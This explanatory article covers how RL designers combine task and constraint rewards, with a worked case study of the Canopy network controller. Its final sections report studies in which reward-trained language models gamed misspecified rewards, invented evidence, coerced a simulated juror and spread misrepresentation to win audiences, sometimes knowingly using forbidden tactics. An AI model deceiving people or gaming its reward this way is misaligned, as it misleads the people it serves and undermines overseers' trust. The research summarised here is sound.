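# Weighting a constraint reward against a task reward in reinforcement learning

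## What are the two rewards, and what does the weight do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, gets better at a task by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game or a drive across a simulated room, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Most researchers give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. The environment is usually partly random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the return varies between episodes. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over this randomness.

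Reinforcement learning is guided only by the reward, so a designer who wants a fast robot that also avoids collisions has to account for collisions in the reward. This is usually done by training on a weighted sum of two rewards. The task reward measures performance on the task, and the property reward measures how well the behaviour meets some further condition. The weight sets how much task performance a given amount of the property is worth.

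### Scoring a property

A property is a stated condition on behaviour, such as a joint turning no faster than some speed, a queue's delay staying bounded, or a language model reasoning in the user's language. Someone has to express the property as a number before it can be used in training.

The simplest score is binary. *R3S* (2026), a method for training language models to reason in many languages, includes a language-consistency check that gives 1 if an automatic detector identifies both the reasoning and the final answer as being in the target language, and 0 otherwise.

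Designers can also count satisfied conditions or unsafe steps. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) set several yes/no conditions for each simulated robot. For a cart that balances a pole, the three conditions are that the cart stays on a certain stretch of track, its acceleration stays below a maximum, and the pole turns slowly when it is close to upright. The property reward at each step is the number of conditions satisfied, from 0 to 3. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei instead give the robot a cost of 1 at every step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object, so the cost of an episode is the number of such steps.

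A graded score measures how far the behaviour is from satisfying the property. The language-consistency reward used to train DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a language model that reasons at length before it answers, is the share of words in its reasoning that belong to the target language. If that share rises from 30% to 40%, the reward rises by 0.1. A yes/no score would probably stay at 0, so it would not reward the improvement.

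Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, ran into the same problem in congestion control, which limits how much data a network sender may have in transit at once (the congestion window). One of their properties is that the window must not grow after several steps of high queueing delay. This property covers every input with high delay, including inputs that never came up in training, so they use a verifier, a program that computes a range containing every output the policy could produce on those inputs. If the whole range is permissible, the computation is a certificate, a proof that the policy satisfies the property on those inputs. A yes/no reward based on the certificate would rarely be positive because, as Yang and colleagues point out, there are usually many more ways to fail a property than to pass it. They instead reward the fraction of the range that lies in the permitted region.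 If the possible changes to the window run from −6 to +2 and the property allows only changes of 0 or less, the reward is 6/8, or 0.75.

The choice of score reflects judgements about what is bad. If every unsafe step adds a penalty of 1, a robot that leans gently on a vase for ten steps receives ten times the penalty of one that smashes into it and bounces off within a single step. Changing the weight on the total can't correct this, because it scales both penalties equally.

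### Two formulas for one weight

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both combine their rewards in this form:

(1−λ) × task reward + λ × property reward

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the learner receives the task reward alone, and at λ = 1 the property reward alone. The other common form leaves the task reward at full strength and subtracts a penalty:

task reward − w × cost

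Cost measures constraint violation, and w is the penalty weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) write the reward for a navigation task this way, with a separate w for each of three unwanted behaviours: failing to look at a marker, standing in lava and running out of energy.

The two forms look different but usually amount to the same thing. Let the property reward at each step be K − cost for some constant K, as it is for the cart, where the number of conditions satisfied is 3 minus the number violated. Over an episode of T steps the first formula adds up to

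(1−λ) × total task reward + λ × (K × T − total cost)

which rearranges to

(1−λ) × [total task reward − λ/(1−λ) × total cost] + λ × K × T

If every episode lasts T steps, the final term is the same for every policy. Multiplying the bracket by 1−λ, which is positive for λ < 1, also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So the two formulas rank all policies the same way when w = λ/(1−λ). Discounting changes only the size of the constant final term. However, the argument requires a fixed episode length. If a policy can end an episode early, the final term becomes a bonus for continuing, which a later section discusses.

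| Mixing weight λ | Penalty weight w |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Equal steps in λ produce unequal steps in the penalty weight w. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 2/3 to w, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 2, and w grows without bound as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.5, one unit of cost cancels one unit of task reward. This doesn't mean that both matter equally, because the units are whatever the designer happened to choose. If the task reward is multiplied by ten, the same λ gives the property a tenth of its former influence. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general point in *Position* that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own.

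In language-model training, *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for a correct answer to a reward for correct formatting on mathematics and coding problems, with equal weight, so λ = 0.5. It then adds the language-consistency score, also without a multiplier, and reports that this slightly reduces performance. *Think Natively* (2025), which is on multilingual reasoning, has a comparison model that earns 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language, so λ = 0.1 and a correct answer in the wrong language still earns 0.9.

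*R3S* reverses that order by replacing the weighted sum with three reward levels. A response earns 1 if the answer is correct and the text passes the checks on language, format and repetition, 0.1 if the text passes but the answer is wrong, and 0 if the text fails any check. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore earns 0. No mixing weight below 1 can reproduce this, because a weighted sum always rewards a correct answer to some degree, whatever its language.

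### An exchange rate or a limit

The weight acts as an exchange rate between the task reward and the constraint reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10 and a collision costs 50. If reckless driving allows six more trips for each additional collision, it gains 10 overall, and the policy with the highest expected return will include those collisions. They result from the fine the designer chose, not from an error by the learner.

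The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and let the fine move until the car meets it. The formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a cost limit d. The problem is then to

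maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Sometimes that policy has to randomise, which is never necessary in the ordinary problem without a cost limit. If a fast route has a cost of 10, a slow one has a cost of 0 and the limit is 5, the best policy may be to take the fast route half the time.

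A designer can choose a weight and find out after training how much violation results, or set a limit on violation and let training determine the weight. In the second case the weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and a later section covers the rules for adjusting it. Ray and colleagues consider this difference decisive because nobody can calculate the right trade-off from the desired level of safety before running the learning algorithm. A limit is also in the same units as the cost. Roy and colleagues, for example, want their agent to look at the marker 90% of the time and to stay out of lava 99% of the time. Their costs are yes/no at each step, so the average cost per step is a frequency, and the lava requirement translates directly into a limit of 1% on time spent in lava. The designer can't tell from that requirement whether the matching penalty weight is 0.2 or 5.

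A limit and a fixed weight also differ once the policy is safe enough. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit on cost reflects this because it gives the learner no reason to reduce cost further once the policy meets it. A fixed weight keeps rewarding further reductions, so the learner may give up task performance to achieve them.

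Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, but accept that penalties may suit a soft preference better. If an operator would accept a few more seconds of delay for enough additional throughput, an exchange rate describes that preference more accurately than a limit does. Choosing a sensible limit can also take work. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an unconstrained policy to learn what range of costs to expect.

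### Averages and worst cases

Expected return and expected cost are both averages, so they can hide large differences between conditions. For example, two made-up policies are each tested in ten equally likely conditions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 in every condition | 90 in every condition |
| Violating steps | 0 in nine conditions, 20 in the tenth | 3 in every condition |
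| Average return | 100 | 90 |
| Average violation | 2 | 3 |
| Worst violation | 20 | 3 |

Policy A has better average performance and a lower average violation than policy B, but its worst-case violation is nearly seven times as large. A limit of 2.5 on expected cost would allow A and rule out B. Putting a weight w on average violation does not protect the tenth condition either, because A scores 100 − 2w and B scores 90 − 3w, so A is ahead for every w from zero upwards, and its lead grows as w increases.

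Now suppose the property term measures the worst violation over the ten conditions. A scores 100 − 20w and B scores 90 − 3w, so B scores higher once w exceeds 10/17 (λ ≈ 0.37). A is still the best policy at λ = 0.25, but B is best at λ = 0.5. Whether a heavier weight protects the worst case therefore depends first on whether the property term measures it. Using the verifier in *C3* is one way to measure it, since the verifier's score covers a whole set of inputs at once.

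Researchers can build the same concern into a constraint. Ray and colleagues list two versions that others have tried. One limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. For example, a rule that at most 5% of episodes may have ten or more violating steps would exclude policy A, which has that many in 10% of its episodes. The other limits the average cost over a worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst tenth, the average is 20 for policy A and 3 for policy B. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define worst-case task performance as the lowest expected return over a set of ways the environment might behave, for example with different amounts of friction in a robot's joints.

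### Why designers mix rewards

Designers mix the two signals mainly for convenience. Once the signals are a single number, the problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any standard algorithm can work on it. Each training step takes about as much computation as before. Yang and colleagues began with the constrained problem of finding the highest return among policies that provably satisfy the property. They found it hard to solve directly, so they replaced the constraint with a fixed λ and gave the resulting sum to the learning algorithm that Orca, an existing congestion controller, already used.

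## What happened when a network controller was trained with both rewards?

Yang and colleagues retrained the congestion controller Orca on a weighted sum of its original reward and their verifier's score. They then compared the retrained controller with the original on the same emulated network links. They first called their system C3 and later renamed it Canopy; all the results below are from the C3 version.

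### Congestion control and Orca's reward

A computer sending data over the internet doesn't know in advance how much the slowest link on the route can carry. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender keeps the amount of unacknowledged data within a limit called the congestion window. If the window is too small, the link is idle part of the time. If it is too large, packets reach the link faster than it can forward them and wait in a buffer, which adds delay. Once the buffer is full, the link drops packets.

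The ideal window is roughly the bandwidth-delay product, which is the link's capacity multiplied by the round-trip time when nothing is queueing. For a link with a capacity of 48 megabits per second and a minimum round trip of 50 milliseconds, it is 2.4 megabits, or 300 kilobytes. Buffer sizes are often given as multiples of this product. On this link, a full buffer of one bandwidth-delay product adds 50 milliseconds to the round trip, and a full buffer of five adds 250 milliseconds.

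Cubic, the default congestion controller in Linux, enlarges the window until the link drops a packet. If the buffer is deep, a long queue builds up first. Orca leaves Cubic in charge of moment-to-moment control, but at regular intervals a neural network rescales Cubic's window. The network's inputs are recent measurements such as throughput, loss rate and queueing delay. Its output is a number a between −1 and 1, which sets the window as follows:

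window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The network can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter or enlarge it up to four times. Orca's task reward, which Yang and colleagues call the raw reward, is a ratio of throughput to delay:

raw reward = [(throughput − ζ × loss rate) / delay] ÷ [highest throughput / lowest delay]

The coefficient ζ sets how much packet loss counts against throughput. A controller that gets the highest throughput at the lowest delay, with no loss, receives a reward of 1. Delays up to β times the minimum, where β is greater than 1, are treated as the minimum, so a short queue does not lower the reward. Beyond that point, doubling the delay halves the reward, and so does halving the throughput.

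The raw reward already penalises delay, yet Yang and colleagues found situations in which Orca set the window badly. On one artificial link with changing capacity, the queue was nearly empty and Cubic's proposed window was above 100, but Orca's network repeatedly cut it to below 50, leaving much of the link unused for a long stretch. On another link, the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the delay measurement. Orca had performed reasonably without the errors, but with them it kept a small window even when the measured delay was low.

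### The two properties

Yang and colleagues wrote one property for each kind of failure. The performance property has two rules based on queueing delay, which is scaled from 0 to 1. If the delay has been between 0.75 and 1 for the last several steps, the new window must not be larger than the previous one. If the delay has been between 0 and 0.25, the new window must not be smaller. Neither rule applies in between. Without the low-delay rule, a controller could satisfy the property by always shrinking its window.

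The robustness property requires that the window change by at most 1% when measurement error shifts the measured state by up to 5% in either direction.

Both properties apply to one decision at a time. A controller that holds its window constant at far too large a size satisfies the high-delay rule at every step, even though the queue never drains. A certificate for this rule therefore doesn't prove that delay stays bounded, so the delay itself has to be measured. Yang and colleagues note that properties of action sequences would need a model of how the network responds.

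### How the verifier computes a score

At each training step, the verifier replaces the recent delay measurements with a range, such as 0.75 to 1, and leaves the other measurements at their observed values. A certificate therefore covers all delays in that range, but only for the throughput, loss rate and other measurements observed at that step.

To bound the windows the controller could choose, the verifier uses interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train image classifiers. It passes an interval through the neural network one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b, an interval with midpoint m and radius r becomes

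new midpoint = W × m + b

new radius = |W| × r

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. For an activation function that never decreases, the method simply applies the function to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

A made-up controller with a single delay input x shows how this works. It has two intermediate values and one output:

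h₁ = max(0, 4x − 3)

h₂ = max(0, 4x − 2)

a = 0.75 × h₁ − 0.75 × h₂ + 0.5

Suppose that Cubic proposes a window of 100 packets and that the previous window was also 100. The verifier checks the high-delay rule as follows:

1. The input x runs from 0.75 to 1.
2. This puts h₁ between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 1 and 2.
3. The upper bound on a combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.5. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −1.
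4. Orca's formula turns these bounds into windows of 25 and 200 packets.
5. Compared with the previous window, the change is between −75 and +100.
6. The rule permits changes of 0 or less, so 75 of the 175 units are permitted and the score is about 0.43.

But this controller never breaks the rule. Whenever x is between 0.75 and 1, h₁ is 1 less than h₂, so a is −0.25 and the window shrinks to 71 packets. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The upper bound uses h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, but h₁ is 1 only when x = 1, where h₂ is 2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for a classifier. A quantity that must stay below 0 has a true maximum of −0.3, but the interval method can only show that it is at most 0.6.

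Splitting the range tightens the bounds. If the verifier cuts the interval from 0.75 to 1 into five equal slices, the bounds on a are −0.4 and −0.1 in every slice. The window is then between 57 and 87 packets, which the rule permits, so every slice scores 1. The controller hasn't changed, but the verifier can now prove that it obeys the rule. Yang and colleagues use 5 slices in training and 50 in testing. For the performance property, the verifier reward is the average of the scores for the two rules.

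### How the constraint became a fixed weight

To turn their constrained problem into a weighted sum, Yang and colleagues first replaced the yes/no certificate with a certificate score C, the expected discounted sum of verifier rewards, and required C to equal its maximum, C_max. They then moved the requirement into the objective:

minimise over w ≥ 0, maximise over controllers: expected raw return + w × (C − C_max)

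If the best controller for some w falls short of C_max, raising w lowers the total, so the minimisation keeps raising w. In the ideal version, w grows until the shortfall disappears.

They took this step from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019), which alternates between two updates. One finds the best policy for the current penalty weights, and the other adjusts the weights according to how far that policy is from meeting the limits. The final result is a mixture of all the policies found along the way. At the start of each run, the system draws one of them at random and follows it throughout. Mixing makes intermediate outcomes available, as in the earlier example of taking the fast route half the time.

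Yang and colleagues left out most of this procedure. They fixed w before training, so it didn't rise when the controller violated the property. They also trained a single controller instead of a mixture, and they dropped C_max, which is harmless once w is fixed because subtracting a constant doesn't change which controller is best. Rescaling then gives the familiar sum, (1−λ) × raw reward + λ × verifier reward. At λ = 0.25, a rise of 0.3 in the verifier reward offsets a fall of 0.1 in the raw reward. Both rewards have a maximum of about 1, so the weight is easier to interpret here than in many other applications.

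Even the full procedure would not have fitted their constraint exactly, because Le and colleagues' argument assumes that at least one policy does better than the limit requires. The constraint here required the maximum score, C_max, which no controller can exceed. Le and colleagues suggest loosening the limit slightly in such cases, which here would mean accepting, say, 99% of C_max.

The verifier reward is also unusual because it depends on how the controller would respond to a range of delays, as well as on the action it took. The same action in the same situation can therefore earn a different verifier reward as training changes the neural network. Yang and colleagues still treat the sum of the two rewards as an ordinary reward. They accept that this only nudges the controller towards the property and is unlikely to produce a full certificate.

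### Training on the raw reward alone

The learner trained on 256 emulated links at once, with capacities from 6 to 192 megabits per second and minimum round-trip times from 4 to 400 milliseconds. Each link had a constant capacity and a buffer of two bandwidth-delay products.

Yang and colleagues recorded both rewards during training, including for Orca, which received only the raw reward. Orca's raw reward rose, but its verifier reward fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that the learner can improve the raw reward in ways that make it satisfy the property less. Canopy, with λ = 0.25, reached a higher verifier reward without giving up much raw reward.

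Orca's verifier reward could also have fallen because its neural network became harder to bound tightly, even if the controller behaved no worse. An exact check of the controller at several points in training could distinguish looser bounds from worse behavior, but Yang and colleagues do not report one. Orca's windows on the artificial link show that it did break the low-delay rule in practice, so looser bounds are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

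### Results at λ = 0.25

Yang and colleagues tested each controller five times on each of 22 records of how a link's capacity changes over time. They constructed 18 with sudden or frequent changes. The other four are real-world records, including some from commercial mobile networks. For the performance property, they used shallow buffers of one bandwidth-delay product and deep buffers of five. Neither the changing capacities nor the buffer sizes matched the training conditions.

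At each step of a test, the verifier divided the delay range into 50 slices and checked how many it could certify. The table gives the average share of slices certified, with ranges across types of link and buffer.

| Share of slices certified | Orca | Canopy, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| High-delay rule | 0.24–0.44 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Low-delay rule | 0.14–0.43 | 0.67–0.75 |

Yang and colleagues also counted the steps at which the verifier certified all 50 slices. This happened on 50–66% of Canopy's steps for the high-delay rule and 62–71% for the low-delay rule, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for Orca.

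The two measures are close, which suggests that certification is nearly all-or-nothing at each step. If the lower ends of the two high-delay ranges, 0.54 and 0.50, belong to the same group of tests, then the half of steps without a full certificate contribute only 0.04 to the average, so the verifier certified about 8% of their slices. At those steps, the certificate provides almost no information about how the controller would respond to high delay.

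A missing certificate doesn't prove a violation, so part of the gap between Canopy and Orca may exist because Canopy is easier to certify, not because it behaves better. Canopy trained with feedback from the verifier, and Orca did not. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds start out loose but become much tighter when training uses them, and Mao and colleagues found that training without interval bounds barely tightens them. To guard against this problem, Gowal and colleagues tested their classifiers with an exact solver. Yang and colleagues used the same interval method for training and testing, although the 50 slices make the test more precise. The earlier results may not fully apply to Canopy, because image classifiers are trained directly on the bounds, while Canopy's learner receives them only through a reward.

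Canopy also had lower delay than Orca in measurements of actual traffic, which don't depend on the verifier. Yang and colleagues report that it reduced the 95th-percentile delay, the level that delay exceeds only 5% of the time, by 7–38% on shallow buffers and by 29–78% on deep ones. This is good evidence that the property reward changed the controller's behaviour as well as its certificates.

The effect on utilisation, the share of the link's capacity in use, varied with the buffer size. With shallow buffers, Canopy's utilisation was 0.1% higher than Orca's on the artificial records and 5% higher on the real ones. A shallow buffer overflows soon after delay starts to rise, so a controller that stops enlarging its window at high delay loses fewer packets. Canopy lost 18% fewer packets than Orca on the artificial records and 30% fewer on the real ones. The property reward therefore improved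 both delay and throughput with shallow buffers, probably in part because Orca had trained only with larger ones.

On links with deep buffers and highly variable capacity, Canopy's utilisation was 7.5% lower. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low-delay rule, which applies only once the queue has nearly drained. When the link's capacity suddenly rises, a deep buffer may still hold a long queue, so Canopy is slow to use the extra capacity.

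The tests also compared Canopy with three older controllers. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 13–47% lower than Cubic's on shallow buffers and 57–84% lower on deep ones. Its utilisation was 2–7% higher than that of Vegas, which responds to delay. Compared with BBR, which estimates both delay and capacity, Canopy's delay was 12–37% lower in three of the four groups of tests, but its utilisation was only 92–98% of BBR's.

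Yang and colleagues trained a separate version of Canopy on the robustness property. The verifier fully certified this property on 44–70% of that version's steps, compared with under 5% of Orca's. When the researchers added errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca's utilisation fell by as much as 18% and Canopy's by at most 2%. Orca sometimes did better with the errors because they happened to push it out of a bad decision, so the smaller changes in Canopy's performance are better evidence of robustness than any single gain or loss.

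### Raising the weight

Yang and colleagues also trained Canopy for the performance property with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. The changes in the table are relative to λ = 0.25.

| λ | Penalty weight w | Change in delay | Change in utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | −32% | −8.2% |
| 0.75 | 3 | −42% | −10.1% |

The penalty weight w triples from each row to the next, but most of the change comes with the first increase. Going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.75 lowers delay by a further 10 percentage points and utilisation by about 2. Three values of λ are too few to show whether the effect levels off smoothly or where the largest change occurs.

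Yang and colleagues explain the lower utilisation by saying that a heavier weight makes the learner favour the property over the raw reward. This is plausible, but they report delay and utilisation rather than the two rewards that λ weighs. The raw reward is a ratio of throughput to delay. If utilisation falls by 8.2% and delay by 32%, the ratio of utilisation to delay rises by about 35%, which would suggest a higher raw reward. The raw reward could still have fallen, because it is calculated separately at each step and reducing delay below β times the minimum does not increase it. Heavier weights gave lower delay and lower utilisation, but the results do not show how much raw reward the learner gave up for each gain in verifier reward.

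Making the controller easier to certify may also account for some of the lost utilisation. Mao and colleagues show that interval bounds are exact only if a network's weights satisfy strict conditions on their signs, which limits what the network can compute. They also found that training image classifiers for tight interval bounds improves certified robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. If the same happens in Canopy, a larger λ could reduce utilisation even where the controller already satisfies the constraints.

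### The number of slices

With λ fixed at 0.25, changing the number of slices used in training had an effect much like changing λ. The 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high with one slice as with five. With ten slices, delay was 27% lower than with five, but utilisation also fell. Yang and colleagues explain that more slices tighten the verifier's bounds, which makes the feedback more accurate.

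Greater precision also slows training. Orca completed 29.6 training epochs per second. Canopy completed 17.7 with one slice, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten, because the verifier checks both delay rules for every slice. Yang and colleagues judged five slices and λ = 0.25 the best balance and used them in their main comparisons.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing training methods for image classifiers at a single chosen setting can be misleading. They tuned several methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary accuracy and certified robustness. Many of the settings they found beat the published ones on both measures, and progress in recent years turned out to be smaller than claimed.

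The comparison between Canopy and Orca is also incomplete, because Yang and colleagues tried several values of λ and several numbers of slices for Canopy but trained Orca with the settings from its original paper. Lowering β in Orca's reward would also trade throughput for lower delay, since it would penalise short queues that currently go unpenalised. Retraining Orca with several values of β would show how much of Canopy's lower delay comes from the verifier and how much could be achieved by changing the raw reward.

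## Why does training on the task reward alone produce violations?

Orca's verifier reward fell while it trained on its raw reward. The raw reward had no term for the property, but that alone doesn't explain the fall, since a learner could just as well drift towards the property. Violations can arise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three routes to a violation

Sometimes the behaviour with the highest task return violates the property. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a motorway on which a learner controlled the cars joining from a slip road. They wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the joining cars on the slip road and left them there. This raised the average speed because the cars already on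 the motorway far outnumbered the stranded ones. If the property is that every car must get through, satisfying it lowers the average speed.

In other cases the reward measures the outcome but not how the learner reached it. Suppose a delivery robot gets a higher reward for arriving sooner and has two equally fast routes, one of which crosses a flower bed. Both routes get the same reward, so the one the robot learns to take may depend on which it finds first.

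Violations can also persist because training never includes the inputs that trigger them. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems. One mathematics model already gave harmful answers to 63% of 1,000 harmful requests before this training, and it still did so for 53% afterwards. The mathematics problems gave it little opportunity to unlearn this behaviour.

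Two experiments can separate these explanations. The first is to train a second policy with the property strictly enforced. If it earns as much task reward as the unrestricted policy, the violations were unnecessary. If it earns less, the task and the property probably conflict, although the learner may have failed to find a good permitted policy. The second is to count violations separately on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If they occur mainly on unfamiliar inputs and disappear once training covers those inputs, the training data had a gap. Orca's falling verifier reward fits more than one explanation, because the verifier's ranges included delays that Orca had not been trained on.

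MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) is a benchmark of 134 text-based games with labels for actions that involve deception, killing, power-seeking and similar conduct. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games. A reinforcement learning agent trained only on game rewards scored 29.7 points, against 12.0 for random play, and committed 62% more ethical violations than random play. Another agent, which received a penalty in training whenever a classifier labeled an action harmful, scored 27.7 points and committed 6% more violations than random play.

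The penalty therefore removed about nine-tenths of the excess violations and lowered the score by 7%, so most of those violations were unnecessary for a high score. Random play is a low standard, though, since it includes many violations.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for all three tasks required them to stay faithful to the source.

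For each of 1,024 training items, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personas, who each chose the message they preferred. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. Both methods trained the model on task success alone, with no separate reward for honesty.

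El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items and asked GPT-4o to flag misconduct in the messages. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages flagged before and after training. "Deception" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other tasks. "Other misconduct" means populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe acts on social media.

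| Task | Model and method | Gain | Deception | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | +0.1 | 0.9 → 1.4 | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | – |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | +6.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | – |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | +2.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | +3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 26.7 → 29.9 |
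| Elections | Llama, rejection | +4.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | +5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | +2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

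The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs some of these results incorrectly. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in misconduct. The social media figures are paired correctly. Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5 points, and its disinformation rate nearly tripled.

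Most of the misconduct rates rose, but not in proportion to the gains on the task. Qwen's sales pitches won almost no extra customers after rejection fine-tuning, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. That increase is only about five messages in 1,024, so it may be partly noise. Llama had the largest gains in sales, with small increases in misrepresentation. On social media, it won more often while its disinformation rate fell.

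The checks for misconduct were also narrow. The disinformation check tested whether a message introduced numbers or quantitative claims absent from the source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure taken from another source and miss an invented quotation. Populist language isn't necessarily dishonest, so an increase in it is weaker evidence of a violation.

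El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. The models again won more often. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, relative to their starting rates, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Which kinds of misconduct increase as the models win more therefore depends partly on the audience.

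El and Zou tested one case with real people, who also preferred the trained model. Participants compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The test doesn't show whether false claims caused the preference.

### Training to persuade a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a setting in which fabrication is easier to detect. They took 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had a language model act as prosecutor. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to convince another model, acting as a juror, that the defendant was guilty. They trained on 1,121 cases and tested on the other 100.

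After each turn the juror reported a probability of guilt. A neutral juror began at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was

final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score

where the format score encouraged correctly laid-out answers. The prompt asked the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward had no term for honesty. A third role, the auditor, went to the same model that played the juror. It checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues classed as misaligned. These were either distortive, such as inventing evidence, or coercive, such as telling the juror what to believe.

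Before training, the prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by an average of 0.49 with Qwen3-4B and 0.37 with Qwen3-8B. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average increase was 0.86 for both models, out of a possible 0.9. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one trial over a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the records end in 1913.

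Wei and colleagues also analysed which strategies were associated with conviction across 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the type of prompt. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and coercion had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, so honest methods could earn reward too. These correlations don't show how much each strategy changed the juror's mind.

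The juror's instructions probably increased the prosecutor's reward for inventing evidence. They stated that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true, so a juror who follows them can't penalize the prosecutor for making things up.

Some of the invented claims were not deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether some of these claims were true, the models sometimes said yes. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at rejecting the same claims, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Training on the outcome had made the models invent claims more often and weakened their ability to recognise invented claims.

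### Which remedies helped

Wei and colleagues first tried to guide the models better while leaving the reward unchanged. They listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 games with no misaligned strategies, played either by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini. These steps reduced misconduct at the start, but much of it returned during reinforcement learning. In some games, the prosecutor noted in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it in its argument anyway.

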